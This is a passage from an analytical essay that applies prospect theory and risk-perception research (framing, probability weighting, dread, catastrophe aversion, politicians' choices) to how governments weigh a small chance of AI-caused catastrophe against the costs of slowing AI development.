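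An exponent of 0.88 makes little difference for sums like these, but the effect grows with the range of outcomes. Eight billion deaths are 800 times as many as 10 million, but they count only about 360 times as much (800^0.88), so each death in the larger catastrophe has about 45 percent of the weight of a death in the smaller one. A regulator who multiplies deaths by the value of a statistical life gives them all the same weight. If officials respond to large numbers as the formula describes, they will do less to prevent extinction, compared with smaller disasters, than the regulator's arithmetic recommends. The formula also counts only the deaths, so it leaves out any further loss that someone might see in extinction because nobody comes afterwards.

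### Weighting probabilities

In place of an outcome's probability p, prospect theory uses a decision weight, w(p):

w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The exponent γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, where the 1992 paper calls it δ. A 1 percent chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.040, four times its probability, while a 99 percent chance of a gain gets a weight of only 0.912. The curve is steepest at the two ends, so a change from impossible to barely possible, or from almost certain to certain, matters more than an equal change in the middle.

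If an option has several bad outcomes, the 1992 version of prospect theory ranks them and weights the worst first. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 9 percent chance of a lesser disaster. Extinction gets a weight of w(0.01), or 0.040. The lesser disaster gets the weight of the combined chance minus the weight of extinction, w(0.10) − w(0.01), or 0.130. Per percentage point of probability, extinction therefore gets nearly three times the weight of the lesser disaster. This works against diminishing sensitivity, which makes extinction count for less than in proportion to its death toll.

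Decision weights differ from beliefs, so a person can be quite sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent and still choose as if it were larger. An observer may be unable to distinguish that person from someone who believes the chance is 4 percent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report on the attitudes to risk that AI agents should have, notes that it can be hard to tell the weighting of probabilities from mistakes about them. A cautious AI law is therefore poor evidence for prospect theory unless somebody also recorded how likely lawmakers thought the catastrophe was.

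Together, the values and the weights produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. People avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and seek it when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. The sums below are the median amounts of cash that people in the 1992 experiment treated as equal in value to each gamble.

| Gamble | Expected value | Worth the same as a certain | Attitude |
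|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance to win $100 | +$95 | gain of $78 | Avoids risk |
| 5% chance to win $100 | +$5 | gain of $14 | Seeks risk |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | loss of $84 | Seeks risk |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | loss of $8 | Avoids risk |

Of the 25 people in the experiment, 22 showed all four attitudes. Other researchers have found the same pattern, including among experienced oil executives who considered large but hypothetical gains. A rare AI catastrophe belongs in the bottom row of the table, where people pay $8 to avoid an expected loss of $5.

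The disease problem follows the pattern for likely gains and losses, and the formulas reproduce its results. Saving 200 people for certain scores 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 scores 94, so people take the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths score −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths scores −353, so people gamble.

### Three versions of the 1 percent decision

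In the earlier example, a government could pay 1 unit (C) to remove a 1 percent chance of losing 90 units (L) of the nation's 100 units of wealth, and expected value justified paying at most 0.9 units. Prospect theory's prediction depends on what the government treats as a loss.

**(a) Both options are losses.** Suppose ministers already count AI's future benefits as theirs, perhaps because the budget forecasts include them. Slowing is then a certain loss, C, and continuing is a small chance of a much larger loss, L. Slowing scores −2.25 × C^0.88, and continuing scores 0.040 × (−2.25 × L^0.88). The loss-aversion multiplier, 2.25, applies to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice. The options are equal when C = 0.040^(1/0.88) × L, which is about 0.026L. Ministers will therefore accept a certain loss of up to 2.6 percent of L, or 2.3 units, which is two and a half times the loss that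 expected value would justify.

*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar everyday example. Most people would pay a premium of 15 to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. Under prospect theory's 1992 formulas, they would pay up to about 26.

Logarithmic utility also gave a limit of 2.3 units for this example. The match is a coincidence, but it means that a government willing to pay that much could be following either ordinary expected utility or prospect theory. The two theories give different answers when the size of the disaster changes. If the catastrophe would cost only 10 units, logarithmic utility recommends paying about 0.11 units, while prospect theory predicts 0.26. If it would cost 99 of the 100 units, the figures are 4.5 and 2.5. Judged by the logarithmic rule, people who behave as prospect theory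 predicts are too cautious about moderate disasters and not cautious enough about the very worst.

Prospect theory also changes how much the choice of forecaster matters. Under its formulas, slowing at a cost of 1 unit is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.33 percent, which is lower than both earlier break-even points. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is just above that, so an official who chose this way would slow down whether they trusted the superforecasters or the AI researchers.

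All of this assumes that slowing AI removes the danger completely, and partial protection is much less attractive. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in 1981 that cutting a harm's probability from 1 percent to zero should seem more valuable than cutting it from 2 percent to 1 percent. They had already found that people value insurance that halves a risk at less than half the price of full insurance. If slowing AI only halves the 1 percent chance, then under the 1992 formulas ministers would give up at most 0.84 percent of L, or about 0.75 units. They would therefore refuse to give up 1 unit, whereas a government with logarithmic utility would give up as much as about 1.1. No realistic AI policy reduces the risk to zero, so this could be an important reason for inaction. It could also tempt advocates to describe a partial measure as complete protection.

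**(b) The benefits of AI are gains.** If ministers take the present as their reference point, slowing changes nothing and scores zero. Continuing has a 99 percent chance of a benefit B and a 1 percent chance of losing L. Ministers continue if 0.912 × B^0.88 is greater than 0.040 × 2.25 × L^0.88, which means B is more than 7.1 percent of L. In the example, the benefit has to exceed 6.4 units, while about 0.9 units would be enough by expected value.

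Loss aversion raises the required benefit here because it applies to only one side of the comparison. With λ set to 1, so that losses and gains count equally, the required benefit falls from 7.1 to 2.8 percent of L. But the weighting of probabilities has a larger effect. If ministers kept their loss aversion but used the true probabilities, they would go ahead for any benefit above 1.4 percent of L. Researchers dispute how large λ is, and this is the only one of the three versions in which its size makes a difference.

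The gap between 2.6 and 7.1 percent is a framing effect in national policy. If the benefits of AI are worth 4 units, ministers who already count on them will go ahead, because giving them up would be a loss of more than 2.3. Ministers who see the same 4 units as a bonus will slow down, because 4 is less than 6.4. The catastrophe is slightly larger when measured from the richer future, but this barely changes the figures. As a country builds AI into its budgets and pensions, its reference point should shift from the present toward the expected future, and prospect theory predicts that the country will become more willing to run the same risk.

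**(c) Falling behind a rival is the certain loss.** Many objections to slowing down take this form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as arguing that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". A government that thinks this way chooses between a certain defeat and a possible catastrophe. Both are losses, so λ cancels again, and the question is how large a defeat the government would accept to avoid the gamble.

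| Chance of catastrophe | Largest certain loss accepted, by expected value | Largest certain loss accepted, by prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of L | 2.6% of L |
| 5% | 5% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 15% | 17.6% |
| 25% | 25% | 24.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% |

In prospect theory's terms, a government gambles when it risks catastrophe rather than accept a certain loss that is no larger than the expected loss from taking the risk. The table shows that this happens only when the chance of catastrophe is above roughly 25 percent. At 1 percent, a government that follows prospect theory is more willing to fall behind than one that follows expected value. If being overtaken would be 2 percent as bad as the catastrophe, for example, the first government will hold back and the second will race.

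A government may still race, but usually because of how bad defeat would be. If ministers think that losing to China would be a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe, they should race at a 1 percent risk by either method, so their choice needs no psychological explanation. Some models of an AI race assume a much worse defeat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) initially assumes that a state would consider decisive defeat by a rival exactly as bad as nuclear war or disempowerment by AI. Under that assumption, any chance of avoiding defeat would justify any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. The paper concedes that the assumption is probably unrealistic, because states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines.

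Roussel and colleagues explain why states race or pause using ordinary payoffs, without prospect theory. In their model, two states each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence or race toward it at a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. If the states are closely matched and fear the other's victory more than the catastrophe, both race. If they think the catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. Between these extremes, in some cases each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Adding prospect theory would change little, since at a 15 percent risk the certain loss a state would accept to avoid the gamble rises only from 15 to 17.6 percent of L.

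A weakness of version (c) is that it assumes a government can escape the danger by holding back. If the rival races anyway, holding back gives only partial protection. When it only halves a 1 percent risk, a government that follows prospect theory will accept a defeat of up to 0.84 percent of L, as in version (a), instead of 2.6 percent. This probably does more to explain racing than any general taste for gambling.

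### Gambling and rare catastrophes

Prospect theory predicts that people will gamble to avoid a likely loss but will accept a small certain loss to avoid a rare catastrophe. The disease problem shows this if the numbers change. Suppose one program means that 6 of the 600 people will certainly die, and the other carries a 1 percent chance that all 600 will. The certain deaths score −11 and the gamble −25, so the theory predicts that people will choose the certain deaths. When the same options are described as lives saved, 594 certain survivors score 276 and a 99 percent chance of 600 scores 254, so the theory again predicts the cautious choice, and the reversal found in the original problem disappears.

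Tversky and Kahneman briefly reported some direct evidence about lives. In a question about an epidemic, most people preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. When both probabilities were a tenth as large, most preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 percent chance of losing 100. The numbers of deaths and the ratio of the probabilities were the same in both cases, but most people accepted the risk of the larger loss only when the probabilities were high.

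Prospect theory has the odd implication that the people who gamble are those who think catastrophe is likely. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent will risk losing L rather than accept a certain loss of 45 percent of L, even though the gamble has the larger expected loss. An official who puts the chance at 1 percent will accept a certain loss of more than 1 percent of L to avoid the risk. Most officials who favor rapid AI development seem to think catastrophe is unlikely, so the theory's prediction of risk-seeking doesn't describe them.

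Prospect theory can explain a reckless choice about a rare catastrophe only through its editing phase, when people simplify the options before comparing them. If ministers round a 1 percent chance down to zero at this stage, they will give up nothing to avoid it, go ahead for any benefit at all, and race to prevent even a trivial defeat. Tversky and Kahneman accept that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether, but the theory has no rule for which will happen. Its formula always overweights small chances, giving a one-in-a-million loss a weight about 72 times its probability. An analyst who uses prospect theory to explain why a government ignored a 1 percent risk is therefore assuming that officials rounded it to zero, and needs separate evidence that they did. Psychologists have studied when people ignore small chances.

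The two possibilities are easy to confuse, as Lee and colleagues' paper illustrates. They argue that some disasters surprise people because people treat rare events as impossible, so their formal definition gives rare losses less weight than their true probability. The 1992 experiment found the opposite. Under their definition, nobody would pay the premium of 15 in their insurance example, because a 1 percent chance would count for less than 1 percent.

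### How far the numbers can be trusted

The parameters come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between sure sums and gambles. Most of the gambles involved between $50 and $400, the screen displayed the exact odds, and everyone received $25 regardless of their choices. Individuals were also inconsistent, and their answers to the same gamble in different sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55.

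Tversky and Kahneman describe the weighting formula as a reasonably good fit for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent. The 1 percent and 0.38 percent in the example are both below that range. The students' answers give some idea of the error. The median student would pay $3 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $200, which is 1.5 percent of the loss, and $14 to avoid the same chance of losing $400, which is 3.5 percent. The formulas give 2.6 percent for both. It is safer to say that people pay somewhere between 1.5 and 3.5 times the expected loss, which in the government's case is between about 1.4 and 3.2 units. The direction of the effect is reasonably secure, but small differences, such as the one between 0.33 and 0.38 percent, are not.

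People still overweight small chances when the stakes are high, at least for gains. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata with students at Beijing University, some of whom earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at those stakes, students valued a 5 percent chance of winning at about three times its expected value. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with ruinous losses. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1992 that the fourfold pattern holds for small probabilities "provided the outcomes are not extreme", a condition that human extinction does not meet.

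The gambles used to test prospect theory also differ from AI catastrophe in that their odds are known. People usually prefer bets with known odds to bets with vague ones, except when they feel competent to judge the subject. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that different sources of uncertainty call for different weighting functions, and nobody has estimated one for AI catastrophe. An engineer who works on the models every day and a legislator who has just read about them might give different weights to the same 1 percent chance.

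Prospect theory predicts a person's choices only once their reference point is known, and more precise parameters would not change that. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available". An analyst who picks the reference point after seeing a government's decision on AI can make the theory fit either outcome, by saying that the government regarded the benefits as already its own if it went ahead, or as a bonus if it slowed down. A fair test has to establish the reference point from other evidence, such as whether the finance ministry's growth forecasts already included AI, or whether government strategy documents from before the decision described the country as ahead of its rivals or behind them. Researchers who give politicians hypothetical choices avoid the problem by writing the reference point into the question, but officials deciding on real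 AI policies are not given one.

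## Why people overreact to some rare disasters and ignore others

Prospect theory does not predict whether someone will exaggerate a very small chance of disaster or treat it as zero. Insurance experiments suggest that some people react one way and some the other, even when they face the same odds. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid for insurance against a 1 percent chance of losing money. Some bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss, so the average bid poorly predicted what any one person would pay.

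### Treating a small chance as none

Outside the laboratory, many people ignore rare disasters. Few American homeowners on flood plains bought federal flood insurance in its early years, although the government heavily subsidized the premiums. In 1973 Congress made coverage a condition of many mortgages. The economist Howard Kunreuther, who surveyed homeowners in flood and earthquake zones in the 1970s, concluded that many people do not consider a disaster until its probability passes some personal threshold, and that below it they have no interest in insurance, even when it is very cheap.

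If people use such a threshold, their response to a risk could depend heavily on the period over which an expert states it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues noted in 1978 that an American driver had roughly a 1-in-3.5-million chance of dying on a single trip, but about a 1-in-100 chance over a lifetime of driving. People who saw the lifetime figure were more favorable to seat belts. Similarly, an AI risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 1 percent over a decade and nearly 10 percent over a century.

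However, Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) found in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses* that people bought more insurance against rare large losses than against common small ones when the expected loss was the same. Homeowners who go without flood cover may therefore do so for reasons other than the low probability of a flood, such as expecting the government to compensate them.

The same difficulty arises with AI companies. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that overconfidence and a tendency to judge risks by familiar examples lead AI developers to take too little care over catastrophes. But Trout also lists reasons that involve no error. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prepare for damage far beyond its assets, and it may expect a government rescue. Trout, who works for a company that insures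 AI, proposes making developers buy catastrophe cover from a specialized insurer. That could help whether the cause is psychology or incentives, so its success wouldn't show which was responsible.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic and his colleagues also studied why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls would suggest. In *Rating the Risks*, they asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business and community club, and professional risk experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest, while the experts put it much lower. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths from each activity or technology, but the other groups' ratings did so only loosely.

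The researchers then had people rate each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills many people at once. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable quality. The nine qualities reduced to two underlying dimensions. "Dread risk" combines gut-level fear with a potential for fatal, large-scale harm. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

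Ordinary people's fear of nuclear power reflected both their feelings and their beliefs about how many people it could kill. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were a disastrous one, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that this expectation of disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll. Opposition to AI may likewise come from a high estimate of the danger as well as from dread.

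The pattern has held up in later studies. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the ratings with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of the hazards had barely changed, with nuclear power second only to handguns, and dread had more influence than in the 1970s. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, added newer worries such as fake news and surveyed 382 people. The two dimensions appeared clearly in the average ratings but only modestly in individuals' answers, so they describe how a population sees risk better than how a particular minister does.

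Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey also found that the more benefit people saw in an activity, the less risk they saw in it. In reality, a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. If officials think the same way as the people studied, those most excited about AI's economic promise will also give the lowest estimates of its dangers, and disagreements about probability will partly reflect how much officials like the technology.

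### Ease of recall and probability neglect

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008), writing about judgments of global risks, explains it with Tversky and Kahneman's question of whether a word is more likely to begin with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people choose the first letter because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park", but R is more common as the third letter.

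The memory of a recent disaster can make another seem more likely. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes research in which people living near a nuclear plant in China rated the risk of an accident much higher after the Fukushima accident in Japan than before it. But a disaster can also make some aspects of a hazard seem less bad. In *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, McDaniels (1988) surveyed a small sample just before and just after the 1986 accident and found that dread of nuclear power rose while its perceived severity fell. This may be because people had imagined something worse. A first serious AI accident could likewise make people more afraid of AI but less inclined to believe that it could cause human extinction.

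Public discussion can make a danger easy to recall even without a disaster. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, a 1999 article by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how one person's expressed fear makes a danger more familiar to others, who then repeat it and make it more familiar. Some people join in because the claim seems more plausible each time they hear it, and others because they don't want to seem indifferent. Politicians then face demands to act on a risk even though nobody has learned anything new about it. The spread of extinction estimates in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, had some of these features, though it is reasonable for people to revise their opinions when they learn what a technology's builders believe.

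Sunstein called a different response "probability neglect", in which people who feel strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome is and barely consider how likely it is. The standard evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in which students stated how much they would pay to avoid either a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock.

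| Hypothetical outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability of the shock rose 99-fold, but the payment rose by less than half. If people respond to human extinction as these students responded to the shock, they will care little whether the chance is the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the AI researchers' 5 percent. They will want action at either figure if extinction frightens them, but not if it seems too remote to be frightening.

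### Learning about a risk from a number or from experience

The experiments behind prospect theory told people the odds. In everyday life, people usually have to learn the odds from experience, and this can reverse their choices. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered one group a written choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, and 64 percent took the certain loss. Another group saw no odds but could press buttons to sample each option's outcomes as often as they liked before choosing. Only 28 percent took the certain loss.

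Small samples are part of the explanation. People typically sampled about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per option. Someone who samples a 10 percent risk seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the loss, and the chance rises to 93 percent for a 1 percent risk. Other psychologists reanalyzed the data and argued that luck in sampling accounted for almost the whole effect, so people were giving sensible weight to what they had seen.

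Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, examined the difference between choices based on written odds and choices based on experience, using more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference, but some of it remained when the samples matched the true odds. The remaining difference can be modest. In one experiment in *Mixed Learning Mode*, when people read the odds, 48 percent of choices were consistent with the overweighting of rare events that prospect theory predicts, compared with 43 percent when they learned from experience.

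People's experience with AI so far does not include a catastrophe. A legislator who reads in a briefing that the risk is 1 percent has only that number to go on. A company leader who has released a dozen models safely also has a run of good outcomes, and these experiments suggest that those outcomes will make the number less persuasive. They should have little influence, because if each release carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, a dozen in a row would still be safe about 89 percent of the time. The experiments used small sums of money and did not involve AI, so whether company leaders actually discount the risk in this way is unknown.

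### Numbness to large numbers of victims

Slovic calls people's failure to respond in proportion to a growing number of victims "psychophysical numbing." In a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people stated how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, about eleven times as many lives for the same grant.

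The respondents in this study seem to have reacted partly to the share of threatened people saved, which was 60 percent in one case and 34 percent in the other. For AI, judging by proportion could work against the diminishing sensitivity described earlier, which leads people to underweight the largest death tolls. A policy that prevents extinction saves everyone, whereas one that saves 10 million people in a world of eight billion saves about 0.1 percent. People who judge by proportion might therefore care too little about the smaller catastrophe. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' figures are far too small to show which effect would be stronger.

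### Whether people are averse to catastrophes as such

Policy commentators sometimes claim that society would rather suffer many small accidents than one large one with the same expected number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich call this preference catastrophe aversion and reviewed the experiments on it. They define one risk as more catastrophic than another with the same expected number of deaths if its probabilities are more spread out toward very few and very many deaths, which statisticians call a mean-preserving spread. Formally, risk d is more catastrophic than risk d′ if E[f(d)] ≤ E[f(d′)] for every concave function f (one whose slope never increases). This condition is stricter than having a larger variance, so it cannot rank every pair of risks.

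Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the definition with the US president and vice president, who do not travel together. If every flight had a 1 percent chance of crashing, the possibilities would be:

| Travel plan | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Separately | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% | 0.02 |

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should fly together, because this nearly eliminates the chance that some of them will be left to grieve. Someone who is averse to catastrophe would have them fly separately, so that a single crash could not kill all four. The two choices differ because of what is lost when people die together, and neither depends on misjudging probabilities.

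Of the 19 entries in Rheinberger and Treich's table of studies involving lives, 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show aversion to it, and three show mixed results. In one study, 222 people considered 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground. Twenty percent thought the deaths would be worse in a single accident, while 67 percent thought they would be worse in separate ones.

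Some of these studies are weak tests of attitudes to catastrophe. In one by Keller and Sarin, a health officer has limited serum for 100 islanders. Sharing it equally leaves each with a 10 percent chance of dying, while giving it all to 50 of them leaves those 50 with a 5 percent chance and the others with 15 percent. All but one of the 53 participants shared it equally, which is technically the more catastrophic option. But the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 with equal sharing and 2.96 without it, so the risk of a very large death toll is almost the same. Participants' answers to a separate question about fairness confirm that they were choosing the fairer option.

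Catastrophe aversion also depends on the type of hazard. A Japanese team led by Itaoka found it in choices about nuclear accidents, while Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents, where six deaths in one crash counted about as much as 4.5 deaths in separate crashes. This fits the research on dread, since people feel more in control when driving than when living near a reactor.

In two of the studies, public officials' responses differed from the public's. A group of 22 senior French administrators showed strong catastrophe aversion, although they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking about their duties. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, while about 40 percent of administrators preferred to prevent large accidents, 40 percent preferred to prevent small ones, and the rest were indifferent.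 Officials may therefore be more concerned about large disasters than voters are. They may also face less blame for neglecting such disasters, because participants in one of Rheinberger's studies said that a planner should be held responsible for repeated small accidents, but attributed a rare large one to chance.

These results are a problem for prospect theory. If people overweight small probabilities, they should usually be averse to rare catastrophes. Sunstein's example compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200. Expected deaths are equal, but prospect theory's 1992 formulas make the rare catastrophe count for about 14 times as much. Sunstein feared that governments would instead give the catastrophe the lowest priority, and Rheinberger and Treich list his work among the evidence against catastrophe aversion. They conclude that either people do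 not weight probabilities in this way when lives are at stake, or other influences such as numbing are stronger. However, nearly all the studies involved hypothetical choices, and most concerned risks to fewer than 1,000 people, so they are weaker evidence about human extinction than about accidents such as train crashes.

### How descriptions of AI risk change people's concern

Campaigners have tested which descriptions of AI's dangers persuade people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate success, so the prospect of mass death does not seem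 to explain why the existential risk messages did badly. People may have found extinction by AI harder to picture than a weapon.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that want to mobilize the public. They attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth, but the test measured neither. It also had only three messages per theme, so one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Choosing a message as compelling takes much less commitment than contacting a legislator.

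Internet searches for "AI regulation" reportedly stayed near zero after prominent warnings of extinction but rose in August 2025, when news organizations covered suicides linked to chatbots. The availability heuristic would predict this pattern, since a single named victim gives people an example to remember, but this is only one episode. The rise also complicates the idea that people ignore rare events, because such deaths are rare among chatbot users.

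Critics of the focus on extinction worry that it distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, describes a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday while AI is already causing harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none.

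Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, participants who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The next, larger experiment found no such drop. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

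Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But the critics also worry about politicians' time and research money, which are more limited than people's concern. A minister can worry about both problems and still have only one bill to introduce this year, and experiments with headlines can't measure this kind of trade-off.

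Participants in the same study rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as the impact of immediate harms. This looks like numbness to large numbers, though the ten-point scale gave them little room to express how much worse extinction would be than harms such as job losses.

A longer, more personal argument can have a larger effect than headlines. At the Harvard event described earlier, the median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction or disempowerment rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range after about an hour of talk, moderated conversation and questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The study had no comparison group, the speaker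 co-wrote it, and people may have felt pressure to agree. Still, the newcomers also became more confident after hearing one case for a probability that experts dispute. Officials who get their first briefing on AI risk from a persuasive advocate, on either side, may react similarly.

### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues that societies neglect unprecedented catastrophes because they have no experience to learn from. In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, people suffer repeated losses and may eventually agree on rules, but rare global disasters give them no examples to recall. Wiener calls this the "unavailability heuristic". Large numbers of victims also leave people numb. The threat of punishment is also a weak deterrent, because a disaster may be too large for those responsible to pay for, or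 may destroy the courts that would judge them.

Wiener predicts that experts will worry more than the public about unprecedented catastrophes, the reverse of the pattern for nuclear power. The evidence on AI does not support this. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks. Hatz and colleagues, reviewing earlier surveys, note that the voters considered the risks both more likely and more harmful than the experts did. But the risks included discrimination and economic harm as well as extinction, so the survey is only a partial test of Wiener's prediction.

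The public has noticed the danger. In a July 2023 poll that the Harvard study cites, 70 percent of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The subject had reached the White House and Downing Street by the end of that year, and the resignation post of September 2026 brought it to a much wider audience. Novels and films gave people vivid images of hostile machines long before any real example existed, so an AI catastrophe may be easier to imagine than other unprecedented disasters.

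People give AI a lower priority, though, when they have to compare it with other problems rather than just agree with a statement. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues describe, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Wiener's argument is more convincing as an explanation of that low ranking than as a claim that nobody pays attention. But people who can imagine an AI catastrophe would also rank it low if they thought it very unlikely.

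Wiener's case for precaution does not depend on whether the public neglects the risk. Governments can often wait for a first accident and then write rules, as they have with aircraft and medicines. That approach fails if the first accident leaves nobody able to write rules. Wiener therefore thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason to act in advance than uncertainty, but warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. The argument applies fully to extinction but is weaker for a disaster at the lower end of California's definition, with just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, because a government could learn from such a disaster and act before the next one. The argument also assumes that smaller incidents give no useful warning, but the AI incidents of 2026 have already given governments some experience to learn from.

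## Whether politicians choose as prospect theory predicts

Most of the experiments described so far tested students or members of the public. Politicians could choose differently, because they make consequential decisions for a living and because standing for office, winning a party's nomination and winning an election may filter out certain kinds of people. Over the past two decades, political scientists have persuaded serving politicians to answer the same sorts of questions that psychologists put to students, though none of the questions concerned AI.

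### The disease problem in three parliaments

The most detailed results come from Belgium, Canada and Israel. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave members of parliament (MPs) and ordinary citizens the disease problem, which describes the same options as either lives saved or lives lost. The paper's online supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, gives figures for 154 MPs, whom the researchers interviewed in 2014, and 1,557 citizens, who answered online. The table compares their answers with those of the students in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment.

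| Who answered | Chose the gamble when reading about lives saved | Chose the gamble when reading about lives lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 28% | 78% | 50 points |
| MPs, 2014 | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Citizens of the same countries | 36% | 71% | 35 points |

The wording affected MPs' choices about as much as citizens'. Sheffer and colleagues conclude from this and other tasks that politicians are as prone to such anomalies as other people, or more so. For the disease problem, "as prone" is the safer conclusion. MPs chose the gamble somewhat more often than citizens in both versions, but the gap could be due to chance, and in the raw answers it is only three to six percentage points in each country. Only 29 Israeli MPs took part, too few to show whether the wording affected them.

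The Canadian group also underrepresented the governing Conservatives, who held 54 percent of the seats but made up about a third of the MPs interviewed. People running a government may choose differently from people whose job is to criticize it.

In a second round of interviews, 382 MPs considered a government loan program that had invested $500 million and fallen short of its planned returns by either $50 million or $200 million. Officials wanted another $100 million, which they projected would recover both the shortfall and the new money. About 84 percent of MPs voted to extend the program, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that MPs are more likely than citizens to stick with a project because of the money already spent on it.

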